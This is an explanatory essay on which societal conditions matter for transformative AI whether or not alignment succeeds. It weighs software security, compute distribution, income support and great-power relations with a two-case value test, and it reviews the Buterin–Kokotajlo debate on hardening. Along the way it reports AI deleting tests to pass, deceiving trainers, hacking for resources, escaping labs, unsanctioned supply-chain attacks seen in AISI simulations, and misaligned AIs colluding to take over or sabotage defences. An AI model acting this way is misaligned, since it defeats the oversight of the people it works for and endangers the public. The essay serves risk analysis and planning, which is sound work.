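# Societal conditions that shape the outcome of transformative AI whether or not alignment succeeds

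## What societal conditions are and why alignment leaves them open

Societal conditions are features of the world outside an AI system that affect how the arrival of very capable AI turns out. Examples include the security of ordinary software and a government's ability to notice an emergency and act on it. These conditions matter whether or not AI systems do what people intend, though discussions of the risks of advanced AI usually begin with that question. Systems that do what people intend can still cause a disaster if the wrong people use them, and the damage from systems with other goals depends partly on how well defended the world is.

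### Basic terms

Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The term comes from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) makes this comparison and adds a more detailed test. AI passes if it can do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that drives such a transition, or if it can do, at about the cost of human workers, the jobs that make up most full-time employment or more than half of world wages. Surveillance systems or autonomous weapons would also qualify if they became the main cause of a change that large. AI can therefore be transformative without having a human-like mind or being good at everything.

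The definition of transformative AI is loose. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compared four versions and found all of them somewhat ambiguous, for instance about what counts as a radical change in welfare, wealth or power. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser reports that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it.

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend. If a firm asks an AI to make a program pass its tests, an aligned system fixes the program, while a misaligned one might delete the tests. Some writers call an AI aligned only if it serves humanity as a whole, which would exclude an AI that obeys a thief. The first definition is useful because it separates the question of whether an AI does what somebody wants from the question of who that somebody is.

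An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI speeds up AI research, causing very rapid technological progress. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that it would probably fit a century of progress into less than a decade. Their calculation starts from the computing power available for running AI models, which grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the efficiency with which models use it, which grows about tenfold. Together these allow 25 times as much AI labour as the year before, a growth rate of 2,400%, while human research effort grows by about 4% a year. Once total AI labour rivals total human labour, the combined effort would grow at close to the AI rate.

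MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by replaying the last hundred years at ten times the speed. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. In the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev. People and legislatures do not speed up with the technology, so decisions are made as if everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. The estimate assumes that current trends last until AI matches human researchers, and they concede that fields which need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, would gain less. Even a much smaller speed-up would strain institutions that work to fixed timetables.

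Resilience is the ability of a society to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. A hospital with backup power, for example, is more resilient to an attack on the electricity grid than one without. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) uses the word more narrowly, to mean the capacity to adapt. Hardening means making a target more difficult to attack before any attack comes. For example, two US government research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, foresaw that AI tools for finding software flaws would spread, and paid for work to protect infrastructure in advance. The offence-defence balance is how easy it is to attack something compared with defending it. AI shifts the balance towards defence if defenders get the strongest models first and repair flaws faster than attackers with older models can exploit them, and towards offence if an attack takes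 hours to write but a repair takes months to reach every machine.

### Two scenarios

Suppose first that alignment succeeds and a general-purpose model does what its user asks. A criminal asks it for emails that will trick an arms manufacturer's staff into giving up their passwords, and it writes them well. The model has done what it was asked whether or not the theft succeeds. The outcome depends on the company's defenses, which Bernardi and colleagues trace in a similar example. The criminal needs names and contact details, which the company can make hard to find. The emails then have to fool people, and staff training and warning tools lower the odds. A stolen password is less useful if opening sensitive files also takes a colleague's approval. Even if files are stolen, the company may have planted false documents among the real ones, so that a buyer cannot rely on them.

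Obedient AI could also help a would-be autocrat seize power. Lukas Finnveden, in the governance list of Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024), points out that a leader who attempts a coup today depends on subordinates, who can recognise an extraordinary order and refuse it. An army or ministry that ran on AI would lack this check if its systems obeyed particular people without question. Programming them to follow the law as well might not be enough, because a clash between the law and a commander's orders would be unlike anything in their training, and their behaviour would be hard to predict. Finnveden's technical remedies include deciding in advance what the systems should do in such a clash and training them for it. The institutional remedies include controls that stop a few individuals from retraining the systems, and audit rights for opposition parties and allied countries.

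Alignment could fail because developers train AI largely by trial and error, as Karnofsky explains in *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)* on his blog, Cold Takes. When developers are mistaken about some question, they reward the system for giving the wrong answer, and so unintentionally train it to deceive. If a model in a company's data centre acquired goals nobody chose, it might need money and more machines to pursue them. Karnofsky describes hacking into software across the world as one way AI could defeat humanity. How well this would work depends on the software. The model could run on badly maintained servers, but well-maintained ones would force it to keep trying, and somebody may notice each failed attempt.

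There is already some evidence of AI models attacking systems without permission. In September 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Such attacks tamper with software that other people rely on. A plan to take over the world would need acts of this kind, though these attacks are a long way from such a plan.

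Karnofsky puts misalignment first among his priorities and writes that the other issues on his list "seem irrelevant" if misaligned AI defeats humanity. That is hard to dispute for the world after a defeat, and it greatly weakens the case for some items, such as the legal rights of digital beings. It is a weaker objection to conditions that help decide whether the defeat happens at all, such as software security. Nobody knows how much secure software would help against an AI far more capable than every defender. It looks more useful against misaligned systems of roughly human ability, which would have to gather resources gradually. The strength of the objection therefore depends on the condition, and each one needs testing against both cases.

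Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, makes the same division in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He lists "autonomy risks" separately from "misuse for destruction" and "misuse for seizing power", as Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO Worries Humanity May Not Be Mature Enough for Advanced AI* reports. He also doubts that social and political systems are mature enough for the power that AI will bring. Quartz described the essay as partly a sales pitch from a company in the race it warns about. That is a fair reason to discount the essay's urgency, but not the distinction it makes between the risks.

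### How the idea developed

In his overview, Karnofsky looks for issues where action before transformative AI arrives could make a large and lasting difference. He rejects the view that AI will only bring sooner the future people would have had anyway, which would leave nothing special to prepare for. Besides misalignment, he lists power imbalances between countries or coalitions, how people first use AI, new forms of intelligent life, policies and norms that might persist through rapid change, and the speed of development itself. He doubts that anyone can design policies today that will reliably improve a radically different world. He is confident of only two broad aims, that AI should not defeat humanity and that good decision-makers should make the key decisions.

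This doubt applies most strongly to proposals that depend on forecasting what a transformed society will want. A government does not need such a forecast to work on reducing exploitable flaws in its power grid.

Finnveden's governance list is part of Forethought's *Project Ideas for Making Transformative AI Go Well* (2024), a series that proposes projects on governance during explosive growth, the quality of public reasoning, the rights of digital minds, fallback plans for misaligned AI, and cooperation between AI systems. Finnveden judged that most of these projects would be valuable even if aligned AI were guaranteed, and that some would be especially valuable if misaligned AI were inevitable. In a 2025 Forethought publication, MacAskill and Moorhouse argued more broadly against the "all or nothing" view that success at alignment would take care of everything else, partly because they expect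 some problems to arrive before an aligned superintelligence that could solve them.

### Changing capabilities and adapting society

Bernardi and colleagues (2024) describe harm from AI as the end of a causal chain. Someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, a user does something dangerous with it, and this causes an initial harm that has wider effects. Capability-modifying interventions act on development and diffusion. For example, a company might decline to build a dangerous ability, train its model to refuse certain requests, or offer online access without releasing the model itself. Adaptation reduces the damage without changing which capabilities exist or who has them. It can make the dangerous use harder or more costly (avoidance), make it less likely to succeed (defence), or limit the consequences afterwards (remedy). Climate policy similarly distinguishes cutting emissions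 from preparing for the warming that happens anyway.

The paper works through three threats, the last of which includes the misaligned case.

| Threat | Avoidance | Defence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election manipulation with synthetic media | Criminal penalties; proof that account holders are human | Tools that trace or detect AI-generated content | Impartial investigations; in extreme cases, a new election |
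| Terrorist cyberattacks on infrastructure | International agreements to prosecute attackers; better detection of intruders | AI that finds and patches flaws; shared warnings | Backup systems; drills for restarting the power grid |
| Loss of control to AI decision-makers | Limits on automating high-stakes decisions | Human oversight; audits; protection for whistleblowers | Removing harmful AI from its role; shared incident reports |

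One reason not to rely on controlling AI capabilities is that a given level of capability gets cheaper to reach over time. In 2020, the compute (the computing power used to train and run AI models) for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that, and by 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3 used. Rules for every model above a fixed level of ability would therefore apply to smaller and smaller developers. Rules for only the most advanced models at any given time may stay workable, as Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge, but they would not stop less advanced models from spreading.

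AI capabilities can spread quickly. In its 2025 evaluations, AISI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were 6 to 10 months behind the best models at cyber tasks. In 2026 it measured a narrower gap. It cautioned that open-weight models might not match the best models' most recent jumps as quickly.

Safeguards also fail. Some developers release models without them, and small teams can cheaply strip them from models they have downloaded. Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after the company made it available to researchers. When safeguards hold, they can also block good uses. A model with no knowledge of virology, for example, is of little help to either a terrorist or a medical student.

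This doesn't show that adaptation will work. Bernardi and colleagues make no claim about how likely their three threats are or how effective the measures they list would be. They also note that societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. AI may allow much less time. That is a reason to keep controls on capabilities as well, because delaying the spread of a dangerous ability gives everyone else longer to prepare.

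### Five conditions

Software security is how hard it is to break into the programs that run banks, hospitals, power grids and AI companies. It limits what criminals and misaligned models can reach.

Pandemic defence is the capacity to prevent, detect and contain disease outbreaks. According to the World Economic Forum's *At biosecurity's frontier, risks and resilience are on the rise* (2026), natural outbreaks remain more likely than deliberate ones, but the threat of deliberate release is growing.

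State capacity is a government's ability to learn what is happening, decide what to do, and do it. An intelligence explosion would leave less time for each of these.

The distribution of compute means who owns and can use the chips and data centres that AI runs on. MacAskill and Moorhouse want these spread across democratic countries so that no small group gains overwhelming power. Cold Takes raises the opposite worry, that dangerous capabilities could spread too widely before anyone has assessed them. This condition fits Bernardi and colleagues' scheme less neatly than the others do, because whoever holds the chips also influences which capabilities get built.

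Institutional trust is people's willingness to believe and cooperate with institutions such as courts, health agencies and election authorities. It is valuable only where those institutions deserve it. Synthetic media can erode this trust even when nobody is fooled, because once voters know that convincing fakes exist, a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as fake.

### AI capability in December 2026

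Recent hacking results show most directly why readiness matters now. In April 2026 a model completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network for the first time. By 1 December, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models had compromised a better-secured network in every completed run, without human help and with no deliberately planted way in. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access, so the result does not show what an ordinary user could do against a well-guarded company. Capability is still rising quickly, however. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured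 by the time a human expert would need, had been doubling every 4.7 months. Newer models have since exceeded earlier projections. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says organisations must reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The systems that need protecting are also coming to depend on AI. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that US critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard against the risks.

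## Testing whether a condition matters with and without alignment

Any proposal to improve a societal condition needs two estimates, because nobody yet knows whether alignment will succeed. Call the first a. It is what the improvement is worth in the aligned case, where powerful AI does what its developers or users intend. Call the second m. It is what the same improvement is worth in the misaligned case, where the AI pursues other goals. If p is the probability that alignment succeeds, the expected value of the improvement is

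value = p·a + (1 − p)·m

Both estimates compare the same world with and without the improvement. The misaligned case may be dreadful and m still positive, as long as the improvement makes it somewhat better. A negative number means the improvement does harm. Any unit works if both estimates use it, such as the percentage-point reduction in the chance of a global catastrophe.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose better software security is worth 2 if AI is aligned, because it hinders criminals and hostile states that have obedient AI. If AI is misaligned, it is worth 0.5, because it slows some systems but makes no difference to others. If the probability of alignment, p, is 0.7, the expected value is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 1.55.

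A policy of spreading compute widely, again with invented numbers, might be worth 3 in the aligned case because a small group would find it harder to dominate everyone else. In the misaligned case it might be worth −4, because more people could build dangerous systems and nobody could easily switch them all off. With p = 0.7, the expected value is 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 4 = 0.9. It falls to zero at p = 4/7, or about 57%, and below that the policy does more harm than good.

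| Probability of alignment (p) | Better software security (a = 2, m = 0.5) | Spreading compute (a = 3, m = −4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.85 | 2.3 |
| 0.7 | 1.55 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | −0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | −1.9 |

Improving software security helps at every value of p, so people who disagree strongly about alignment can still agree to fund it. Spreading compute is better than improving security if p is above about 0.82, but harmful if p is 0.5. On these numbers, compute matters more than software security whether or not alignment succeeds, but that isn't enough to determine whether to spread it or concentrate it. Anyone using the test therefore has to apply it to a change in a stated direction, such as spreading compute, rather than to a condition as a whole.

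The same problem arises well beyond compute. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, sorts interventions along an axis from control to distribution. Limiting the best models to trusted parties, for instance, protects against misuse but also gives those parties power over everyone else. Barak thinks neither extreme is likely to end well.

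Some projects have value only if alignment succeeds, or only if it fails. Forethought lists backup plans that would nudge misaligned systems towards somewhat better dispositions, in case people lose control of them. The value of these plans if alignment succeeds, a, is roughly zero, so whether to fund them depends almost entirely on how likely misalignment is.

The formula holds p fixed, but some improvements change p. Suppose a leading lab pauses to correct a half-finished model, and thieves steal the code and launch it anyway. Better security at the lab would have raised the chance of alignment. For small changes, the calculation must then add the change in p multiplied by the difference in value between an aligned and a misaligned future, which may be enormous. If that difference were 100 on the invented scale, security that raised p by one percentage point would add 1 to the 1.55 above.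 Soto (2024), in *Comparing Alignment to other AGI interventions*, built an earlier model for such comparisons, mainly to find out whether work on cooperation between AI systems could rival work on alignment.

People who cannot agree on p can still use the two estimates. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures, which differ in AI capability, security and four other respects. It assigns them no probabilities and invites officials to check how a policy would fare in each. RAND, an American research institute, looks for "no regret" investments, which its *Planning and Preparedness* says would benefit societies whether or not a new risk appears. This standard is so demanding that it would reject spreading compute even for someone 95% sure of alignment, because the policy does harm if alignment fails.

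### Hardening against a misaligned superintelligence

The 0.5 for software security in the misaligned case does not show that people dispute whether hardening software would help at all against a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person.

The best-known exchange concerns *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In one ending, a misaligned AI named Consensus-1 fills the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, lets them spread quietly, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the few survivors.

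Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied that July in *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025). His main complaint is that the leading AI acquires almost unlimited powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly as they are, even though cancer and ageing are cured by 2029 in the same story. He asks what would happen if both sides had the new technology. He reasons that if the strongest AI can turn forests into factories by 2030, the second strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in buildings.

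To estimate protection against biological attack, he multiplies the effects of several defences. Better indoor air might cut transmission by a factor of 4, quickly notifying infected people by a factor of 3, and a simple immune boost by a factor of 1.5. Together they would cut it by a factor of 18, which he thinks would stop any existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles. Constantly sequencing whatever is in the air would make it hard for a pathogen to reach everybody unnoticed. These factors are rough guesses about technologies that few buildings have, though he expects much larger reductions to be possible.

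Buterin expects defenders to win in software in the long run. An attacker with private access to a superhuman bug-finding tool would do a lot of damage at first, but once such tools were public, developers would run them before releasing any code. Bugs would remain where people can't specify exactly what they want, or where they prefer more features to more security, but he thinks neither applies to the systems that keep people alive. Buterin admits he is more optimistic than most experts, and his trend line for falling bug rates comes from a survey by an AI research tool, which is weak evidence for such a large claim.

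The AI could also talk people out of defending themselves. Buterin proposes giving people AI that runs on their own devices and works only for them, so that anyone facing a super-persuasive AI has help from a slightly weaker one that analyses its arguments. If the crucial decisions fall within a few years, it may be enough for politicians, civil servants and key company staff to have this help in time.

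All this holds only if the misaligned AI does not control every police force and army, cannot hack all the defences at once, and does not dominate public information so thoroughly that nobody wants to defend anything. Buterin argues that people need not win a war with such an AI, because a high probability that an attack would partly fail might deter an AI that already holds a powerful position and would be risking it.

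Deterrence of this kind works best on an AI that can wait. Otto and SammyDMartin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, quote the philosopher Toby Ord's point that a model expecting to be replaced within months may have to act as soon as it has any chance. Hardening would make its attempt more likely to fail, but might not discourage it from trying.

Kokotajlo, who led the *AI 2027* project, replied on the forum LessWrong that in the ending Buterin criticises, nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so there are no loyal AIs to distribute. The misaligned AI would also be designing many of the defences. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, imagines it lavishly funding defensive projects, except those that would stop it. Abram Demski, another participant, argued that if the best AIs are all allied, any defence that seriously threatened them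 could never get built or be built badly.

Tom Davidson thought that the AI's developers could catch such sabotage. They could ask the AI for its 50 most promising defensive projects, and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had missed, that would be some evidence of misalignment. Kokotajlo doubted that people who suspected the AI would ever get others to agree that it was misaligned. He pointed out that OpenAI doesn't carry out the governance reforms that outside experts would put first, yet few people conclude that it is evil. He accepted that it would be different if the whole company distrusted its AI. Davidson's check also depends on experts recognising the missing idea, which gets harder as the technology moves beyond what they understand.

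A second disagreement is about how far behind the defenders can be. Kokotajlo grants that a friendly AI of similar strength could prepare countermeasures in time, but he thinks a six-month lead for the misaligned AI is probably too long. He would feel better if several US companies were within three months of the leader. At least one of them would still need an aligned AI, though, and he expects the extra work of alignment to delay it by more than three months. Davidson replied that large physical projects take years whoever is in charge, so a defender six months behind might still be fine.

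The value of a six-month lead depends on how AI capability grows, as Buterin explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours. If every AI doubles in capability twice a year, the leader stays twice as capable as a rival six months behind. If growth is faster than exponential, the ratio widens. Suppose capability is inversely proportional to the time left before some date. A leader with 12 months to go is then 1.5 times as capable as a follower with 18, but a leader with one month to go is 7 times as capable as a follower with seven. The worst case would be a single leap, such as the discovery of nanotechnology, that let its discoverer find all the other improvements first. Buterin's case is therefore much stronger in a world of steady growth.

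Having several rival AIs doesn't help if all of them are misaligned. Lukas Finnveden argued in the same discussion that they would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. Another participant suggested that one of the AIs might do better by siding with humans in return for, say, 80% of all future resources. Thane Ruthenis replied that people could neither verify nor enforce such a bargain.

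In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky makes a related point about much weaker systems. He estimates that whoever trains the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year. If copies across the world coordinated against people, having different companies and governments own them would offer little protection. This is also a problem for the hopeful view of hardening, because AIs would not need to be superintelligent to overwhelm defenders.

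Eliezer Yudkowsky questions whether anyone will build the defences. If defensive AI naturally keeps ahead of destructive AI, he asked, where is the AI that talks people out of AI-induced psychosis, and why did nobody build it beforehand? He added that even Covid-19 did not lead governments to end research that makes viruses more dangerous, or to invest massively in early defences. His examples are better evidence of what happens by default than of what a determined effort could achieve. They do mean that Buterin's second-strongest AI would still need someone to fund defences such as the lamps.

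Kokotajlo concedes that a real conflict would probably be messier than his story and that slower progress leaves more room for defence, and he shares Buterin's worry about relying on one dominant AI. They still disagree, mostly about whether an aligned AI of comparable strength would exist when it was needed.

### What buying time is worth

In an older LessWrong thread, *How much does cybersecurity reduce AI risk*, a computer scientist asked how much safer the world would be if vulnerabilities in important software fell to nearly zero, even in old devices. Several replies were discouraging. One person wrote that a godlike superintelligence would win anyway, and that an AI that can manipulate people doesn't need a software flaw.

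A more careful reply argued that cybersecurity helps only by giving people time to do something else, and gave two examples. In the first, a lab close to dangerous capabilities might pause to work on alignment, and security would keep others from stealing and launching the unfinished system. In the second, a prototype below human level might escape its test environment before anyone noticed that it was misaligned. If security kept it inside, the lab would find the misalignment and could use the delay to correct it.

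Even if a condition only buys time, in both of these examples that time could decide whether alignment succeeds. This benefit belongs in the extra term for changes in p, and it could easily be larger than m. If nobody used the delay, it would be worth almost nothing.

Another reply described an AI with uneven abilities, superhuman with code and text but clumsy with robots. Secure software would take away its best weapon, hacking. The AI might eventually learn to act in the physical world, but that needs experiments, which take time. The same person noted that work on provably secure software can begin before anyone knows what kind of AI it will have to stop.

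The main practical objection in the thread is cost. One rough estimate put losses from software failures at tens of billions of dollars a year, and the cost of building everything to verifiable standards at trillions. It assumed that about 30 million human developers would take 5 to 10 times as long to do their work. Cheap AI programming undermines that assumption. As Barak points out, when code costs almost nothing, a company no longer has to choose between fixing bugs and adding features.

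### Physical limits and many AI powers

In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, RAND researchers Vermeer and Heitzenrater give a different argument for hardening, which is that even a superintelligence has to obey physics and mathematics. They imagine two people exchanging a message that an AI is trying to read. As the AI becomes more capable, the pair take their keys offline, shield their equipment from radio leaks, adopt encryption meant to withstand quantum computers, and finally switch to a one-time pad, a random key that is as long as the message and used only once. No AI can break a properly used one-time pad, however intelligent it is. But it can still try to persuade one of them to hand over the key, so Vermeer and Heitzenrater suggest requiring several people to approve anything important. Each extra person makes it more likely that the attempt fails or that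 somebody reports it.

*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a reply by the forum writer Otto, argues that the listed safeguards are weak. The Stuxnet computer worm infected computers that had no internet connection, and deceiving people gets around much shielding and encryption. Repeated security reviews may take years, and a fast intelligence explosion would not leave that much time. Hardening today's world would also do little against weapons based on new science. Otto's hardest question is how much would need protecting before an AI could no longer kill 1% of the population and frighten the rest into obedience, given that weapons already exist, water can be poisoned and cars can be hacked.

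The example of Alice and Bob is limited, because securing one message is far from securing a civilisation. Otto still wants the work to continue, because defences that stopped a superintelligence at the point of attack would work whether its goals were its own or came from a criminal, a rogue state or an ambitious company. This reason closely fits the two-case test. Alignment does not give the same protection, because a bad actor can remove it from a model that anyone can download.

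Waiting until a misaligned AI has spread across the world looks much worse. In a separate RAND analysis, Vermeer judged that the existing tools for stopping it at that point are unlikely to work reliably. Shutting down much of the internet would disrupt essential services and still might not reach every copy of the AI. Programs that find and destroy a rogue AI remain speculative, and people could lose control of them too.

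Aligned AI could defend a world with several AI powers. Otto and SammyDMartin consider two kinds of attack on such a world. An AI might work its way into the economy and strike once it was well placed, or it might attempt a quick "blitz" soon after escaping from a lab. They recommend overlapping layers of defence, so that an attack that gets past one layer can be stopped by another.

A layered defence can still fail, however, if an attacker needs to win in only one domain to take over. To use invented numbers, if three independent layers each stop 80% of attacks, only 0.8% get through all three. But if an attacker could take over by winning in any one of five domains, such as biology, hacking or persuasion, and each independently has a 95% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is about 77%. Otto and SammyDMartin state as a theorem that offence breaks the whole defence if it can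 win in one domain that is sufficient for takeover.

Otto and SammyDMartin also describe a legal handicap for defenders. A defensive AI that obeys its owners must respect property and jurisdiction, while an attacker can spread to any server it manages to hack. The defender, however, has lawful access to money, staff and the help of the authorities. In their admittedly speculative table, attackers currently have a strong advantage in biology and a moderate one in cyber conflict, while much of the rest is unclear. Barak expects AI to favour defenders in cyber conflict eventually. Otto and SammyDMartin conclude that a world with many AI powers might face an existential threat even if researchers had solved alignment. On that view, hardening matters even if alignment succeeds.

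These arguments show what m depends on, though they don't give a number for it. m is an average over weaker and stronger forms of misaligned AI. Suppose security is worth 1.5 against misaligned AI of roughly human ability and nothing against a superintelligence, and that the weaker kind accounts for a third of the misaligned case. The average is then 0.5, as in the first example. If the sceptics are right that even this benefit is illusory, m is zero and the value of better security at p = 0.7 drops from 1.55 to 1.4. Someone fairly confident of alignment can therefore fund the work without settling most of the dispute. At p = 0.1 the value drops from 0.65 to 0.2, so a pessimist about alignment has good reason to examine the dispute closely.

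### Income support and great-power relations

Income support during job losses does most of its good if AI is aligned. An obedient AI that does a job more cheaply will still displace a worker. The UK Government Office for Science describes widespread displacement in two of its five scenarios, one where AI systems are fairly secure and one where they are misaligned and companies neglect safety in a race. Barak thinks democratic governments would have to respond to mass economic pain, and would respond better with plans made in advance than in a backlash. He expects growth from AI to pay for a larger safety net, but that is less certain for countries without leading AI companies. In the UK scenario with fairly secure systems, most of the profits go overseas.

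In the misaligned case, income support could not stop an AI takeover and would be irrelevant after one. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky calls mass unemployment a real concern, but says that if such problems were the biggest ones, he would probably still be working to help people in poor countries. Civilisation has survived world wars and huge changes in how people live without seeming close to collapse. The direct value of income support is therefore high for a and close to zero for m. It may also have indirect value if people with secure incomes are less likely to support reckless policies, but nobody in this debate has measured that.

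Relations between the great powers, above all the United States and China, matter a great deal whether or not alignment succeeds. If it succeeds, states can still use obedient AI to fight wars. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes a scenario in which systems that can improve themselves spread from owner to owner until somebody tells one to hide, grow stronger and take over. A government that tried to prevent this by seizing a monopoly on such systems might provoke a nuclear war. If alignment fails, rivalry gives each side a reason to skip safety work, and cooperation is one of the few ways for both to slow down.

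Researchers agree less about how to improve these relations. One proposal is for each country to deter the other by threatening to sabotage its AI projects. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND researcher, argues that this threat is hard to believe because neither side could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and neither could be sure how far along its rival was. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States instead make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter AI-enabled forces. They do not aim to win the AI race or slow it, and they present the strategy as sound whatever course AI takes.

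Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project wants to slow the AI race. In its scenario *AI 2040*, action by the US and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a verified deal would ban rapid intelligence explosions and open frontier research to inspection. It would also let companies in several countries reach similar capabilities, and provide for the destruction of new computing power if the deal collapsed. Semafor reported criticism from people who reject the premise that superintelligence will destroy humanity. If they are right, the plan would be less valuable, but slower competition could still help if alignment succeeds, by lowering the risk of war.

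A policy of winning the race is harder to evaluate than one of improving relations. Barak wants the United States and its allies to keep their lead because he does not think a world dominated by China's present regime would be free. His argument addresses the case where alignment succeeds, since it assumes that the leader's AI obeys the leader. If the AI does not obey, a faster race brings the danger sooner.

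*You don't understand the offense defense balance* argues that hardening through defensive technology probably won't do much to prevent great powers from using AI and biotechnology against each other. It argues that people worried about catastrophe put too much effort into this technology and too little into political institutions that maintain alliances, investigate risks and deal with threats.

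### Failures that combine

So far the test has treated one condition at a time. But Barak thinks that if the transition to advanced AI goes badly, the most likely reason is a combination of failures, none of them catastrophic alone. He calls this a "hot mess" and compares it to the First World War, which no party intended to become a four-year global conflict.

In his outline, people blame AI for heavy job losses, and public anger slows the building of data centres. Computing power becomes scarce, so companies reserve it for their richest customers. Then terrorists use AI in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic. The US government panics and restricts all new models, leaving the best ones to AI labs and the security services. Rumours spread about what these hidden systems can do, helped by an incident or two in which one of them acts outside the lab without permission. China stops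 releasing open models and begins a secret programme. Eventually one side believes it has a large but temporary advantage and is tempted to strike first.

An example with invented numbers shows why such chains deserve attention. Suppose that a disaster requires three failures, each with a 20% chance. If they are independent, all three happen 0.8% of the time. If the first raises the chance of the second to 60%, and the second does the same for the third, all three happen 7.2% of the time, nine times as often. Preventing the first failure is then worth far more than avoiding its direct damage. This is the best argument for giving income support a higher score than Karnofsky's reasoning allows.

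Barak offers the outline as one illustration and says that a hot mess is unpredictable by nature. That makes his claim hard to test, since almost any bad outcome would fit it in hindsight. Karnofsky's point about the robustness of civilisation also counts against his claim, although the past century's shocks did not coincide with a technology changing as quickly as AI.

The outline also involves models that fall somewhere between the aligned and misaligned cases. Barak argues that today's models mostly show "bounded misalignment", meaning that they cut corners or misread what a user wants but do not secretly pursue an unrelated goal. In his story, such a model's unauthorised actions matter chiefly because they frighten people, and a human government, not the model, finally considers attacking. Judged alone, restricting new models after a terrorist attack would look like a sensible precaution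 in either case, but in this sequence it helps start the secret race.

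## Deciding what must be done early and what can wait for better AI

A condition can matter a great deal without needing work now. There is a serious argument for working only on alignment now and leaving nearly all of these conditions until later. The argument is that most of the problems advanced AI brings will arise only after superintelligence exists. If the superintelligence is misaligned, it will take over and the other problems will no longer matter. If it is aligned, people can ask it to solve them, and it will do so better than anyone could today.

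MacAskill and Moorhouse present this argument in their Forethought paper and then reply to it. In the two-case test, accepting it means setting both a and m to zero for early work on everything except alignment. Buterin and Kokotajlo's dispute over hardening is about m, while MacAskill and Moorhouse mainly dispute the claim that a is zero.

They accept that some work should wait. If AI will soon transform drug discovery, people who search for new drugs by hand can make a difference only until then. They see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology or technology for shaping human preferences, because both will probably come late in an intelligence explosion. They would still like a few people to become experts in them, because these technologies could affect other problems. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said that leaving problems to aligned superintelligence is right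 "in many cases, but not in all".

### Why aligned AI may come too late

Some problems will arrive before any AI that could solve them. For example, a small group might use AI of intermediate ability to take over a country or an AI company. The group would then control the superintelligence that came later, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power. If that superintelligence were obedient, it would make the group's position more secure. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come before an AI takeover, because an AI can seize power more easily with help from people who already have some.

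Sometimes people can postpone the problem instead. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement not to send probes to settle other star systems, at least for a while or unless there is wide approval. That would leave time to ask a superintelligence how to govern space, but people would still have to negotiate the agreement early.

The chance to influence some other problems comes well before the problems themselves. Governments are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and these could affect how many drones they build later. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and the last important one has lasted nearly 60 years. They also point out that machine learning researchers can refuse to work for reckless companies, but will lose most of this influence once AI does their research. That may happen soon, since AI already writes most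 of the code at major AI companies, according to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

A norm that lasts for 60 years can also do harm for that long. Karnofsky doubts that anyone can design good policies today for a radically different world, and this doubt applies strongly to this part of the reply. It seems safer to settle early who must approve a decision about space than who owns the asteroids.

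The third part of the reply is that intelligence does little to shorten some delays. New treaties and institutions can take years to negotiate. Political terms last for years, and replacing a chief executive can take months or longer, so anyone who wants more responsible people in charge when superintelligence arrives has to start well beforehand. Those leaders will also need background knowledge they may not have time to acquire once events speed up.

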